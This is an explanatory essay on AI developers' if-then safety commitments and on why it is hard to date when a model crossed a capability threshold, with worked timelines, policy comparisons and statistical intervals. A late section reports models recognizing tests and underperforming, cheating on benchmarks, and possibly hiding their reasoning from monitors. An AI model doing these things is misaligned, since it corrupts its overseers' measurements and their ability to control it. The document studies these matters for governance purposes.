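# Establishing When an AI Capability Threshold Was First Observed

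## Conditional safety commitments and the five dates behind them

A conditional safety commitment, or "if-then commitment", is a promise by an AI developer to take a stated action if one of its models proves to have a stated dangerous ability. The action may be stronger security, a public risk analysis, or a halt to training or release. Most of these promises come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They cover abilities such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or automating AI research. Judging whether a developer kept its promise often requires knowing the day it learned that its model met the condition, and usually only the developer has a record of that day.

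### A threshold, a test and a response

The Carnegie Endowment's primer *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) works through one example in detail. The commitment takes effect at a capability threshold, which a model reaches when it can coach a malicious amateur through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. The primer describes the amateur as someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise, who would have a substantial chance of success with the model's help, for instance above 10 percent.

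If a model reaches that level, the developer may release it only in a form that reliably prevents determined users from extracting such advice. The developer must also store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. Until the developer can do both, it should not release or even keep the model.

Testing for the threshold is difficult because developers can't give amateurs the model and see whether they produce a weapon. They use substitute evaluations instead, sometimes laboratory exercises with a harmless stand-in but far more often sets of chemistry and biology questions that are easier than the real task. A model that fails these questions is probably not dangerous, so a developer whose model passes them loses its simplest argument for safety, though the model may still be harmless. Results also depend on elicitation,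 meaning the prompting, tools and extra training that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. A model that looks harmless under one prompt may do much better under another. A commitment can therefore include a buffer, so that the response is required when tests suggest that the threshold is near.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, also considers two other possible triggers, the computing power used to train a model and numerical estimates of expected harm. Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, and estimates of harm are not yet reliable. Capability thresholds became the usual choice as a compromise between the two. The brief acknowledges that how to determine when a model has crossed one is still an open question.

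*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, a 2026 paper on making such thresholds comparable across companies, contains a useful short test of whether a commitment is working. The test has three parts: a trigger fixed in advance, a result that clearly crosses it, and documented consequences. A developer can supply all three without outsiders knowing when it first saw the result.

### From company policies to law

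METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company policy of this kind followed that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). That policy was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The UK government then encouraged other developers to publish theirs before the AI Safety Summit it hosted that November, according to its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*.

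In May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed a common set of voluntary promises. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), from an online archive of AI policy documents, commits signatories to setting thresholds for intolerable risk and assessing whether their models have breached them. If no safeguard could keep a model's risk below the threshold, they would not develop or deploy it. The closing definitions include the sentence "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but do not specify who should be able to assess this.

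By December 2025, on METR's count, four more companies had joined and twelve developers had published policies. Nine of the twelve policies contained capability thresholds, and eight set conditions for halting development. Law had also begun to build on these policies. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that covers such thresholds, and the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act calls for measurable risk tiers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American state bills with foreign and voluntary rules through June 2026, found that the bills that became law were the modest ones that mirror existing industry practice.

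Conditional safety commitments are now common among the leading Western companies, though the promises have softened. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, even as they published fuller frameworks. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had not published a framework. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria from established risk management. The median score was 18 percent, and they judged many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them.

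### Five dates on one timeline

Training a large model takes weeks or months. Along the way the developer saves copies, known as checkpoints, which its staff can test before training ends. Staff may also start using the model for their own work well before its public release, and some models are never released publicly. Use by the developer's own people and systems is called internal deployment. A public release usually comes with a system card, a document in which the developer reports its tests and safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes such cards as common practice.

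A hypothetical developer has promised to have stronger safeguards in place within 30 days if a model can coach a novice through making a chemical weapon.

On March 2 the model, still in training, acquires the ability, but nobody knows. This is the crossing date, and it is purely a fact about the model. On March 16, the test date, an automated overnight evaluation of a recent checkpoint writes a score above the trigger to a results file. Nobody reads the file until March 23, when a researcher opens it, checks that the score is not a glitch and understands what it means. March 23 is the detection date, when someone at the developer first saw the evidence and understood it.

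On April 13, the determination date, the developer's safety committee formally decides that it cannot rule out that the model has met the threshold. The stronger safeguards go live on April 20. On May 11, the disclosure date, the developer releases the model with a system card that reports the finding. An earlier private notice to a regulator or another outside body would also have counted as disclosure.

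| Clock starts at | Date | 30-day deadline | Safeguards on April 20 are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | March 2 | April 1 | 19 days late |
| Test | March 16 | April 15 | 5 days late |
| Detection | March 23 | April 22 | 2 days early |
| Determination | April 13 | May 13 | 23 days early |
| Disclosure | May 11 | June 10 | 51 days early |

The developer did the same things on the same days in every row, but it broke its promise in two rows and kept it in three. The result in the detection row is the most fragile. If the researcher had read the file on March 20, three days earlier, the deadline would have been April 19 and the safeguards would have been a day late. The only evidence of when the researcher read it might be an access log on the developer's own server, or a chat message.

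None of the five dates is an obviously correct place to start the deadline period. The crossing date is closest to the danger, but holding a developer to it would be harsh because nobody could have known it at the time. The test date is fairer, and a developer gains nothing by leaving results unread, but it penalizes the developer for an overnight score that later turns out to be an error. Detection fits the ordinary sense of "knowing" but depends on one person's state of mind. Determination gives the developer time to check the evidence, but also lets it shift the deadline by rescheduling a meeting. Disclosure is the easiest date for outsiders to check, but the developer controls it completely. Broadly, the developer can choose the dates that leave a clean formal record, while the dates it has less control over are hard for anyone else to see.

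Real cases need not follow this order. A developer may make its determination as a precaution, without ever finding that the model crossed the threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers applied stronger safeguards because their models had triggered early warnings or because they could not rule out that a threshold had been crossed. A model can also gain an ability after release, when somebody gives it better tools or extra training, which puts the crossing date after the system card.

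### What turns on the date

The choice of date most plainly affects deadlines, but it also affects whether a developer continued work after meeting its own condition for stopping. Suppose the invented company had also promised not to deploy a model above the threshold internally without the stronger safeguards, and its staff began using the model to write code on March 30. The company broke that promise for three weeks if the count starts at detection, for one week if it starts at determination, and not at all if it starts at disclosure.

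The date also determines whether a policy change appears to come before or after the evidence. Suppose the company published a revised policy on April 6 that raised the threshold. An outsider who knows only that the committee made its decision on April 13 would see the revision as routine upkeep and have no reason to ask about it. But a researcher had read the score on March 23, two weeks before the revision, which makes the change look more suspicious. It could still be innocent, since the people who rewrote the policy may not have heard about the score.

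Companies often revise these policies. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, four of them dated between February and May 2026. At that pace, an error of a few weeks in a detection date can place the evidence under a different version of the policy. Stelling and colleagues add that when a company publishes neither a change log nor its reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adjustment from a retreat. They credit Anthropic with explaining its February 2026 revision at length, but find that xAI and Google DeepMind weakened wording in their revisions without clear justification. Published reasons help readers judge a change, but they don't establish what test results the company already had when it made the change.

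### Who might want to check, and what they can see

The public, including journalists and independent researchers, sees policies, system cards and company statements. These normally show when a capability was disclosed, but little about what happened earlier. The Seoul text lets companies withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. Anyone with access to a released model can test it, but a positive result shows only that the tested version has the capability, not when the developer knew about it.

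Rival companies see much the same material, plus whatever developers share with one another privately. The date a competitor crossed a threshold can change what their own frameworks require, because some of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined measure a model's risk against what competitors have made available, or allow weaker safeguards if competitors lack them.

Investors gained a more direct stake in November 2026, when Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.3 trillion (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*). Shareholders may now have relied on a safety promise. They can read the company's filings and public documents, but they don't normally see test logs.

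A regulator sees the reports the law requires and can demand more where the law allows it. Under SB 53, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. At Seoul the companies also promised to share more detail with their home governments "as appropriate", a phrase that specifies almost nothing. Belfield's *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) addresses that gap. A year later, Bengio and colleagues still found that policymakers had limited access to information about how developers test their models.

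An auditor's contract determines what it can see. In the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored, Anthropic's roughly annual outside review covered whether the company had followed its procedures, but not the substance. None of the twelve companies committed to letting outside evaluators report independently and without suppression. External auditors may soon be more common because six companies have agreed to hire them by December 31, 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. California's proposals of November 2026, which Hashim and colleagues also describe, include independent monitors for the labs.

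A court can learn more than any other outsider, because it can order a company to hand over messages, logs and drafts and can hear witnesses under oath. But it is the last to look, because there has to be a case first, and it can only obtain records the company has kept.

Employees are the closest to the event, and one of them may have seen the score when it came up. But most know only their own team's work, and they can lose their jobs for speaking out. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic high marks for an anonymous channel through which staff can report breaches of its policy, and Microsoft and xAI also did fairly well on protection for staff who raise concerns. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less on this point. If an employee recalls a date but has no document to support it, the company can dispute it.

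## When the clock starts under company safety policies

Company policies mostly start the clock at the determination date. Anthropic promises a public analysis within 30 days of deciding that a model meets the condition but sets no deadline for the decision itself. OpenAI rarely sets deadlines in days, because most of its duties fall due before a model's release. These policies aren't contracts, but it helps to read them like contracts, checking what triggers a duty, who decides that the trigger has occurred, and how long the company then has.

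### Anthropic's 30-day clause

One of the timing rules in section 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, applies to unreleased models whose potential risks from high-stakes misalignment (sabotage by an AI system that people rely on heavily) or automated research and development significantly exceed those of every model Anthropic has already analyzed in public. Anthropic must publish an analysis "Within 30 days of determining that we have an internally deployed model" of this kind. The clause has since figured in a dispute over Claude Mythos Preview.

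The word "determining" matters because it starts the clock at the company's decision. If the invented developer's committee had put off its April 13 decision until June 1, an analysis under a clause like Anthropic's would have been due on July 1 instead of May 13, and the company would still have kept its promise. The policy doesn't limit the time between the first worrying evidence and the decision.

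The standard for a determination is fairly low because Anthropic has to conclude only that a model *could* pose the greater risk. A company acting in good faith should often reach that conclusion soon after the first serious evidence. But whether the risk "significantly" exceeds that of earlier models is a matter of opinion, and two careful people could decide that it does weeks apart.

This trigger does not cover chemical and biological weapons. A model that stays inside the company and becomes much better at biology, without also raising the other two risks, does not start the 30 days. Chemical and biological weapons do count when Anthropic releases a model to the public. It must then publish an analysis if it judges the model significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has publicly analyzed. Outsiders can easily check the timing of that duty because a release is public.

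### Coverage dates and the regular reports

Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report, a general assessment of its models' dangers, every three to six months. Each report describes the situation on a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. The report must include every model publicly available on that date. It must also include any model in internal use on that date if Anthropic has determined, by the time of publication, that the model poses significantly greater misalignment or research risks than the models in earlier reports.

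If a report has a coverage date of August 1 and comes out on August 31, it won't cover a model that staff begin using on August 2. The next report may not appear until the end of February, almost seven months after that first use. The 30-day clause should lead to earlier disclosure, but only if someone makes the determination. The August report would also omit a model already in use on August 1 if Anthropic had reached no conclusion about it by August 31.

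Anthropic uses a coverage date because it wants Risk Reports to be more thorough than system cards and to stay useful for months, which is hard if writers must keep adding last-minute developments. A report may include information from after that date, but the company doesn't promise that it is complete. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), the first since the change, has separate sections on the coverage date and on unreleased models.

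Under the policy's rules for regular reports, Anthropic will treat an internal model as posing significantly greater risk, at a minimum, if it is deploying the model for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Because this criterion depends on how staff use the model, usage logs could show when it was met. The 30-day clause in version 3.4 has its own definition, which doesn't mention autonomous research, so it is unclear whether such use alone would oblige Anthropic to make the determination that starts the 30 days.

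Internal use can also begin before the company has finished its tests. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) keeps the text of a goal, retired that October, under which the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, "can (and usually will)" allow temporary internal use before an alignment audit is complete. The company then had "a reasonable period of time" to finish the audit and seek a second approval. The audit mainly examines how a model tends to behave, and less what it can do. But misalignment is one of the two risks in the 30-day clause, so the evidence for a determination might arrive well after staff had started using the model.

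### Who decides, and who checks

The 30-day clause identifies whoever makes the determination only as "we." That job probably falls to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes judgment calls about how the policy applies. The policy is clearer about who handles the regular reports. Internal experts draft each report, colleagues comment on it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. They then send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders with a role in choosing directors. The board and the trust must also approve a report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers pose the same risks anyway.

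Outside review of a Risk Report is mandatory if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust believes the public version leaves out too much for a reasonable outside researcher to judge the conclusions. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request a review in other cases. A late determination may therefore delay outside review as well as the publication of an analysis. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that Anthropic told investors on November 10, 2026 that it had determined that the research threshold was met. Anthropic based this determination on the models it expected to build, not on any current one.

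When a review does take place, the rules are fairly strong. Reviewers can have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve the choice. They receive the report within a week of the board receiving it, with almost nothing removed, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. Their review covers the report's reasoning, gaps and redactions. A reviewer could ask when staff first saw a result, but Anthropic expects only to "invest some time" in answering follow-up questions, and reviewers have no right under the policy to inspect the underlying records.

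The roughly annual procedural review seems a more natural place to check dates. An outside firm could count the days between a determination and publication, but it would need a dated record of the determination, which the policy doesn't explicitly require. Even with that record, the review could find a company fully compliant after it had waited three months to decide, because no rule prohibits waiting.

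Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026) sets a target of January 1, 2027 for "comprehensive, centralized records of all our critical AI development activities", which AI systems would search for security threats and suspicious behavior by people or models. If these records included evaluation results and who opened them, they could show quite precisely when a capability was detected. However, Anthropic designed the project for security and has not specified how long it will keep the records or how an outsider could tell whether someone had changed them. The policy does call for published updates on the project, with outside review, once the research threshold is reached. The Roadmap's targets are public goals, not hard commitments, and in May 2026 Anthropic postponed one of them, the first phase of a security research project, from May 15 to September 30 because it had moved staff and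 resources to other security work.

### From testing intervals to determinations

Earlier versions of the policy relied more on fixed testing intervals. The first, from September 2023, required tests at least every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its most recent round three days late (Anthropic, 2026). It said that the extra time had allowed better elicitation, and that the three-month interval encouraged testing often rather than testing well. The second version therefore required a full assessment after six months of accumulated improvements to a model, or after a fourfold increase in effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware.

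A three-day delay is trivial, but a reader can understand and measure that kind of failure. The reader still had to take Anthropic's word for it, since a fixed interval doesn't prove when the tests happened, but it does give an auditor something to compare the records with. Version 3.4 has no testing interval. It calls for "significant effort" in investigating the case for risk, and the remaining regular deadline is for the Risk Report.

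Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Its successor, version 3.0 (February 2026), replaced much of that promise with duties to analyze and publish, including the 30-day clause. The 30 days have always run from "determining", but the comparison that Anthropic has to make changed over the following months.

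Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.0, an internal model counted if it could pose significant risks "above and beyond" those of the company's public models. Version 3.1, effective April 2, changed the comparison to models covered by an earlier Risk Report. By version 3.4, the comparison was with all models whose risks Anthropic had publicly analyzed anywhere, including in a system card.

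These differences can decide whether the clause applies, and the changes did not all loosen it. If Anthropic has described a powerful unreleased model in a Risk Report and then starts using a second internal model with about the same risks, the second model would count under version 3.0, because both are riskier than anything on public release. It would not count under 3.1 or 3.4, because the earlier report already covers a model like it. If Anthropic has instead released a strong new model, with a system card, since its last Risk Report, an internal model no riskier than that release would not count under 3.0 or 3.4. It could count under 3.1, because no Risk Report yet covers the new release.

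The clause also now covers fewer risks. In versions 3.0 and 3.1, it applied to risks from any of the policy's capability thresholds, including those for chemical and biological weapons. The narrower wording probably dates from version 3.3 in May, whose changelog entry lists a refined approach to updates on individual models.

Anthropic's record of these changes is uneven. The policy requires it to log differences between versions, and the entry for 3.1 describes a clearer research threshold, the use of internal feedback and the company's freedom to pause. The entry doesn't list the new basis for comparison, which would have to fall under "minor edits for style or clarity" even though it altered when a deadline applies. Anthropic did publish a marked-up copy in which a patient reader could find the change. There is also a sensible reason for the change, since a fresh analysis of a risk that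 Anthropic has already described adds little.

### OpenAI's release gates

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 15, 2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, for instance by giving a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat. OpenAI must then have strong safeguards in place before release and suitable security during development. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat, such as enabling an expert to develop a dangerous novel pathogen. OpenAI must then have safeguards during development too, and must "halt further development" until it has specified what those safeguards should be.

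For the High level, the important event is usually the release, because the safeguards must be ready by then. When staff first suspected the capability matters less, provided they reached a conclusion before launch. It matters more for models used internally. A model at the High level in cybersecurity needs protection against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment, so a developer that gave the model to its whole staff in March and reached its conclusion in May would have to explain why it deployed the model first.

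At the Critical level, the duty arises if a model under development "reaches" the threshold. Read literally, the duty starts on the date the model crosses the threshold, but in practice it cannot take effect until OpenAI recognizes the crossing. One of the two tests for Critical self-improvement can be met only after AI progress has run at five times the 2024 pace for several months. The other test, a superhuman research agent, could be met earlier but requires more judgment.

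The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across OpenAI, oversees the framework and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions, so everyone in this chain works for OpenAI or sits on its board.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company meets its duties under California's SB 53 and the European code of practice. Its second and third risk tiers for biology and cybersecurity use largely the same descriptions as High and Critical. Before a release, OpenAI runs automated evaluations, having set in advance the performance levels that suggest a model may have reached a threshold. Experts then look at further evidence. The final decision is "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and OpenAI sets no deadline for it.

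The framework does set some time limits. Every six months OpenAI must decide whether to update the Model Report, its formal record of a leading model's risks and safeguards. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. A company that releases models frequently could use that last exception often. If OpenAI has reasonable grounds to think that its earlier case for a model's safety no longer holds, it will update the report "as appropriate" after a new assessment, but the framework sets no deadline for this. OpenAI promises to publish material changes to the framework itself, and the reasons for them, within 30 days.

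Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also began with fixed testing intervals. The first version, in May 2024, set the aim of testing models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of further training. The 2025 revision added an aim to tell governments when a model has reached a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, but it set no deadline.

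### The duties side by side

| Duty | What triggers it | Who determines | Deadline to determine | Deadline to disclose | Records | Outsiders who see them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: analysis of an internal model | Significantly greater misalignment or research risk | "We"; probably the Responsible Scaling Officer | None | 30 days after determination | The published analysis; no explicit duty to log when evidence arrived | The public sees the analysis |
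| Anthropic: analysis of a released model | Release of a significantly more capable model | "We" | By release, in effect | At release | The published analysis | The public |
| Anthropic: regular Risk Report | The calendar | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | None for including an internal model | Every 3–6 months, up to 30 days after the coverage date | Report and internal feedback | The public sees a redacted report; the trust and some reviewers see more |
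| OpenAI: safeguards for High or Critical models | Model reaches the threshold | Safety Advisory Group recommends; leadership decides on safeguards | Before release, in effect, for High | At launch, usually in a system card | Capability and safeguards reports | The public sees the system card |
| OpenAI: Model Report update | Earlier safety case materially undermined | OpenAI, by "holistic judgment" | None; six-monthly check on whether to update | None in days | Model Report and written justification | Outside experts, if OpenAI consults them |

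The longest gaps are in the rows for unreleased models. A release forces a company to make a decision and usually to publish something. Internal use requires neither, and many of the risks in these policies, especially those from automated research, begin with internal use.

### How much discretion a company needs

Companies have good reasons to keep some room for judgment. A strict rule triggered by one score might be easier to verify but worse at identifying danger. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it can't yet specify in detail beforehand which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. It wrote in the July changelog that its research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In February 2026 the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of that threshold, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and took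 more subjective assessment than it would like.

Early alarms can also be false, as OpenAI acknowledges about its own evaluations. If every high score started a public countdown, a company would publish many warnings that it later had to withdraw. It might also run fewer or less sensitive tests. Starting the clock only when the company determines that a model has crossed the threshold avoids penalizing it for testing.

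Publishing detailed results on biological weapons could help somebody build one, and describing security measures could help a thief. Anthropic may redact its reports for these reasons, and to protect trade secrets and privacy or comply with the law. Under a revision in effect since July, it must disclose that each redaction exists and try to give a brief reason. The revision also narrowed guaranteed access to the unredacted report from all regular-clearance staff to at least 200 employees, which leaves fewer people able to notice that something is missing.

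If the company chooses when to "determine", it also chooses when the 30 days begin, so the deadline is close to optional. Delay doesn't require bad faith. People who hope that a model is safe will find it easy to ask for one more test, and there is usually another one worth running. The temptation to delay is presumably greatest where the consequences are most serious, as with OpenAI's instruction to halt development at the Critical level.

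Companies have a strong case for discretion over what a result means, but a much weaker one for discretion over whether to record when it arrived. OpenAI already sets performance levels that suggest a model may have reached a threshold. It could log the day a model first hits such a level, and who saw the score, and still be free to conclude that the alarm was false. A policy could then allow, say, 45 days to decide or to explain in writing why more time is necessary. That would put some pressure on testers, and Anthropic's experience with the three-month interval suggests that such pressure can lower the quality of their work. But a deadline that a company can extend by giving a written, dated reason is much gentler than the old interval. The date itself would not help anyone make a weapon, but competitors might learn from it how fast a company is progressing, which is an argument for showing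 it privately to an auditor or regulator.

Anthropic has also shown that a duty can take effect without a difficult determination. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. Making that comparison still takes some judgment, but far less than deciding whether a model could dramatically accelerate research. Anthropic published the report for Opus 4.6 even though it had decided that the model was below the threshold.

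Independent reviewers have mostly looked at broader questions than how determinations are dated, but their findings on verification are relevant. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomed the Risk Reports and the Roadmap for improving transparency, but noted that they "still largely rely on self-reporting". It also said it was better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep promises it wouldn't follow in practice. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay published on the day of the rewrite, Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy, though readers could easily think the policy was more binding. These are fair defenses of softer commitments, but they don't help much with dates, because a company can be candid about how little it has promised and still leave outsiders unable to tell when a promise took effect.

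Anthropic has since announced plans that could reduce this reliance on its own reporting. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company proposes to embed evaluators from several outside organizations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. These evaluators might see a test result the same week staff do, but version 3.4 of the policy doesn't yet require anyone to show it to them.

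## Why capability tests give a range of dates

Developers test saved checkpoints at intervals, so even a perfect record of those tests would only narrow the date a model acquired a capability to the period between the last test that ruled the capability out and the first that did not. Suppose the invented developer's overnight evaluation on March 16 was its first since February 16, when an earlier checkpoint had clearly failed. An outsider with both results could say only that the model crossed the threshold sometime in those 28 days.

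When both results are clear, the range is as wide as the gap between the tests. Unclear results make it wider. Results also arrive some time after the developer saves the tested checkpoint. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report on industry practice, puts the testing time for a model near a threshold at a few days to a couple of weeks, and longer if the first findings are worrying.

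### Four checkpoints and one threshold

Suppose a developer sets its threshold at solving half of all tasks of a certain kind, and tests for this with a sample of 40. Four checkpoints, saved a week apart, solve 15, 18, 22 and 27 of them. With so few tasks, the score depends partly on luck, so each score is compatible with a range of true success rates. One standard way to calculate that range is the Wilson interval:

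$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the share of tasks solved, $n$ is the number of tasks, and $z$ is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. In week 1, $\hat p$ is 0.375, so the numerator is 0.423 ± 0.158 and the denominator is 1.096, which gives an interval from 24 to 53 percent. Over many repeated tests, about 95 percent of intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

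| Week | Solved | Score | 95% interval | Cannot rule out 50%? | Best estimate at least 50%? | Confidently above 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 of 40 | 37.5% | 24–53% | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | 18 of 40 | 45% | 31–60% | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | 22 of 40 | 55% | 40–69% | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | 27 of 40 | 67.5% | 52–80% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the policy applies as soon as the developer cannot rule out the capability, the model meets the condition in week 1. OpenAI's 2026 finding on its Astra model was of this kind, that it could not rule out a capability. If the policy goes by the best estimate, the date is week 3, and if the developer must be confident that the model is above the threshold, it is week 4. The choice of rule moves the date by up to three weeks, which is most of a 30-day deadline.

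With 40 tasks, any score from 14 to 26 is too close to the threshold to show whether the model has crossed it. If a checkpoint from the week before had solved 10 tasks (a confidence interval of 14 to 40 percent), the developer could be confident only that the model crossed the threshold during the four weeks between that checkpoint and the last one, even with weekly tests. With 400 tasks and the same four percentages, the developer could rule out the capability in weeks 1 and 2 and be confident of it in week 3, so all three rules would give the same date.

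Tests of advanced abilities are often small because good tasks are expensive to write. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, mention one benchmark of 15 mathematics problems and another of 75 machine-learning competitions. They recommend Wilson intervals or a Bayesian alternative over the usual textbook formula, which makes error bars too narrow when there are few tasks. In their simulations with 100 questions, the textbook formula's 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 92.5 percent of the time. If a model fails all 40 tasks in a test, the textbook formula gives an interval from 0 to 0 percent, which wrongly implies that the model could never succeed, while the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 9 percent.

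All these intervals account only for chance variation in the sample, and other errors can be much larger. The intervals also assume that the tasks are independent, which is doubtful if, for example, ten of them concern the same laboratory procedure.

### Elicitation

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, says that a claim about a model that leaves out the test's prompts, tools and settings is "really just a claim about a testing configuration." The audit cites Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models and found that models that fail without tools often succeed once testers set them up better.

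Suppose somebody finds a prompt in June that raises the week 1 checkpoint's score from 15 tasks to 27. This would show that the model could already do in week 1 what the developer had confidently seen only in week 4, so the latest plausible crossing date would become three weeks earlier. The detection date would stay the same, because nobody had the prompt at the time. Whether the model "had" the capability in week 1 depends partly on whether the policy means ability with the methods available then or with any method discovered later, which few policies specify.

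Testers try to avoid underestimating what a model can do. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some keep versions of a model with fewer safety restrictions, because a model that refuses dangerous questions can look incapable of answering them. Some add a margin for future techniques, or treat results as valid for a limited time, since abilities that testers can't elicit at launch may become accessible months later.

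Capability tests can miss abilities that a system has. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions if users asked in Morse code. Testers discovered this only after the system's release. The paper concludes that testing cannot yet establish that a system lacks a particular dangerous ability. If so, the early end of the date range is less certain than it looks, because a test that seemed to rule the capability out may have missed it.

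### Measurements near the limit of a test

Once the best models solve nearly all of a benchmark, it is saturated and no longer distinguishes between them. METR's time horizon provides the clearest figures on this. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model completes half the time. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months.

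In March, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 was hard to measure because the task set was nearly saturated. The best estimate of the model's time horizon was about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A developer that had set a threshold at 20 hours could not have used those tasks to tell when a model reached it.

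The date also depends on how the results are analyzed. METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake that spring, which lowered its estimates of some recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed much more.

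The last column below shows each error in calendar time, as how long the frontier would take to grow by that amount at 3.6 months per doubling.

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on the measured horizon | Equivalent in time |
|---|---|---|
| METR's correction | Up to 20% lower | 5 weeks |
| Counting failed human attempts | 28–47% higher | 1.3–2 months |
| A systematic error in human task times | 2.3 times higher or lower | 4.3 months either way |
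| 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 | From 5.3 to 66 hours | 13 months |

This conversion is rough because the trend covers successive public models, and a single training run may progress faster or more slowly. But it suggests that for a threshold defined by time horizon, measurement error can easily exceed a 30-day deadline.

### Models that recognize tests, or cheat on them

Errors can move the apparent date in either direction. If a benchmark's answers have leaked into the training data, or the model finds a way to cheat, the date will be too early. If the model recognizes that it is being tested and holds back, the date will be too late. Bengio and colleagues found that models were recognizing tests and exploiting loopholes in them more often, and warned that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

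Testers can check whether a model underperformed on purpose or cheated. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it had an AI system review the model's reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, and it also found many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). OpenAI's answers to a list of questions made METR more confident in its measurements. Reviews like this require access to the model's reasoning, and they get harder if models learn to hide what they are doing.

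### Thresholds that rest on judgment

Many thresholds are not defined by a number. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) found that its members' policies all depend on whether a model gives a "significant," "meaningful" or "material" boost to people trying to make biological weapons, and that developers have to judge what this means. A single evaluation is unlikely to show whether a model gives such a boost, and it was still unclear which combination of evidence would.

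The policies also use different baselines for comparison. As of May 2025, Anthropic compared the model with the online resources of 2023, and OpenAI compared it with the tools available in 2021. The older baseline is presumably weaker, so if the two thresholds were otherwise identical, the same model would tend to cross OpenAI's first. Amazon compared the model with other publicly available tools, so its baseline rises as those tools improve.

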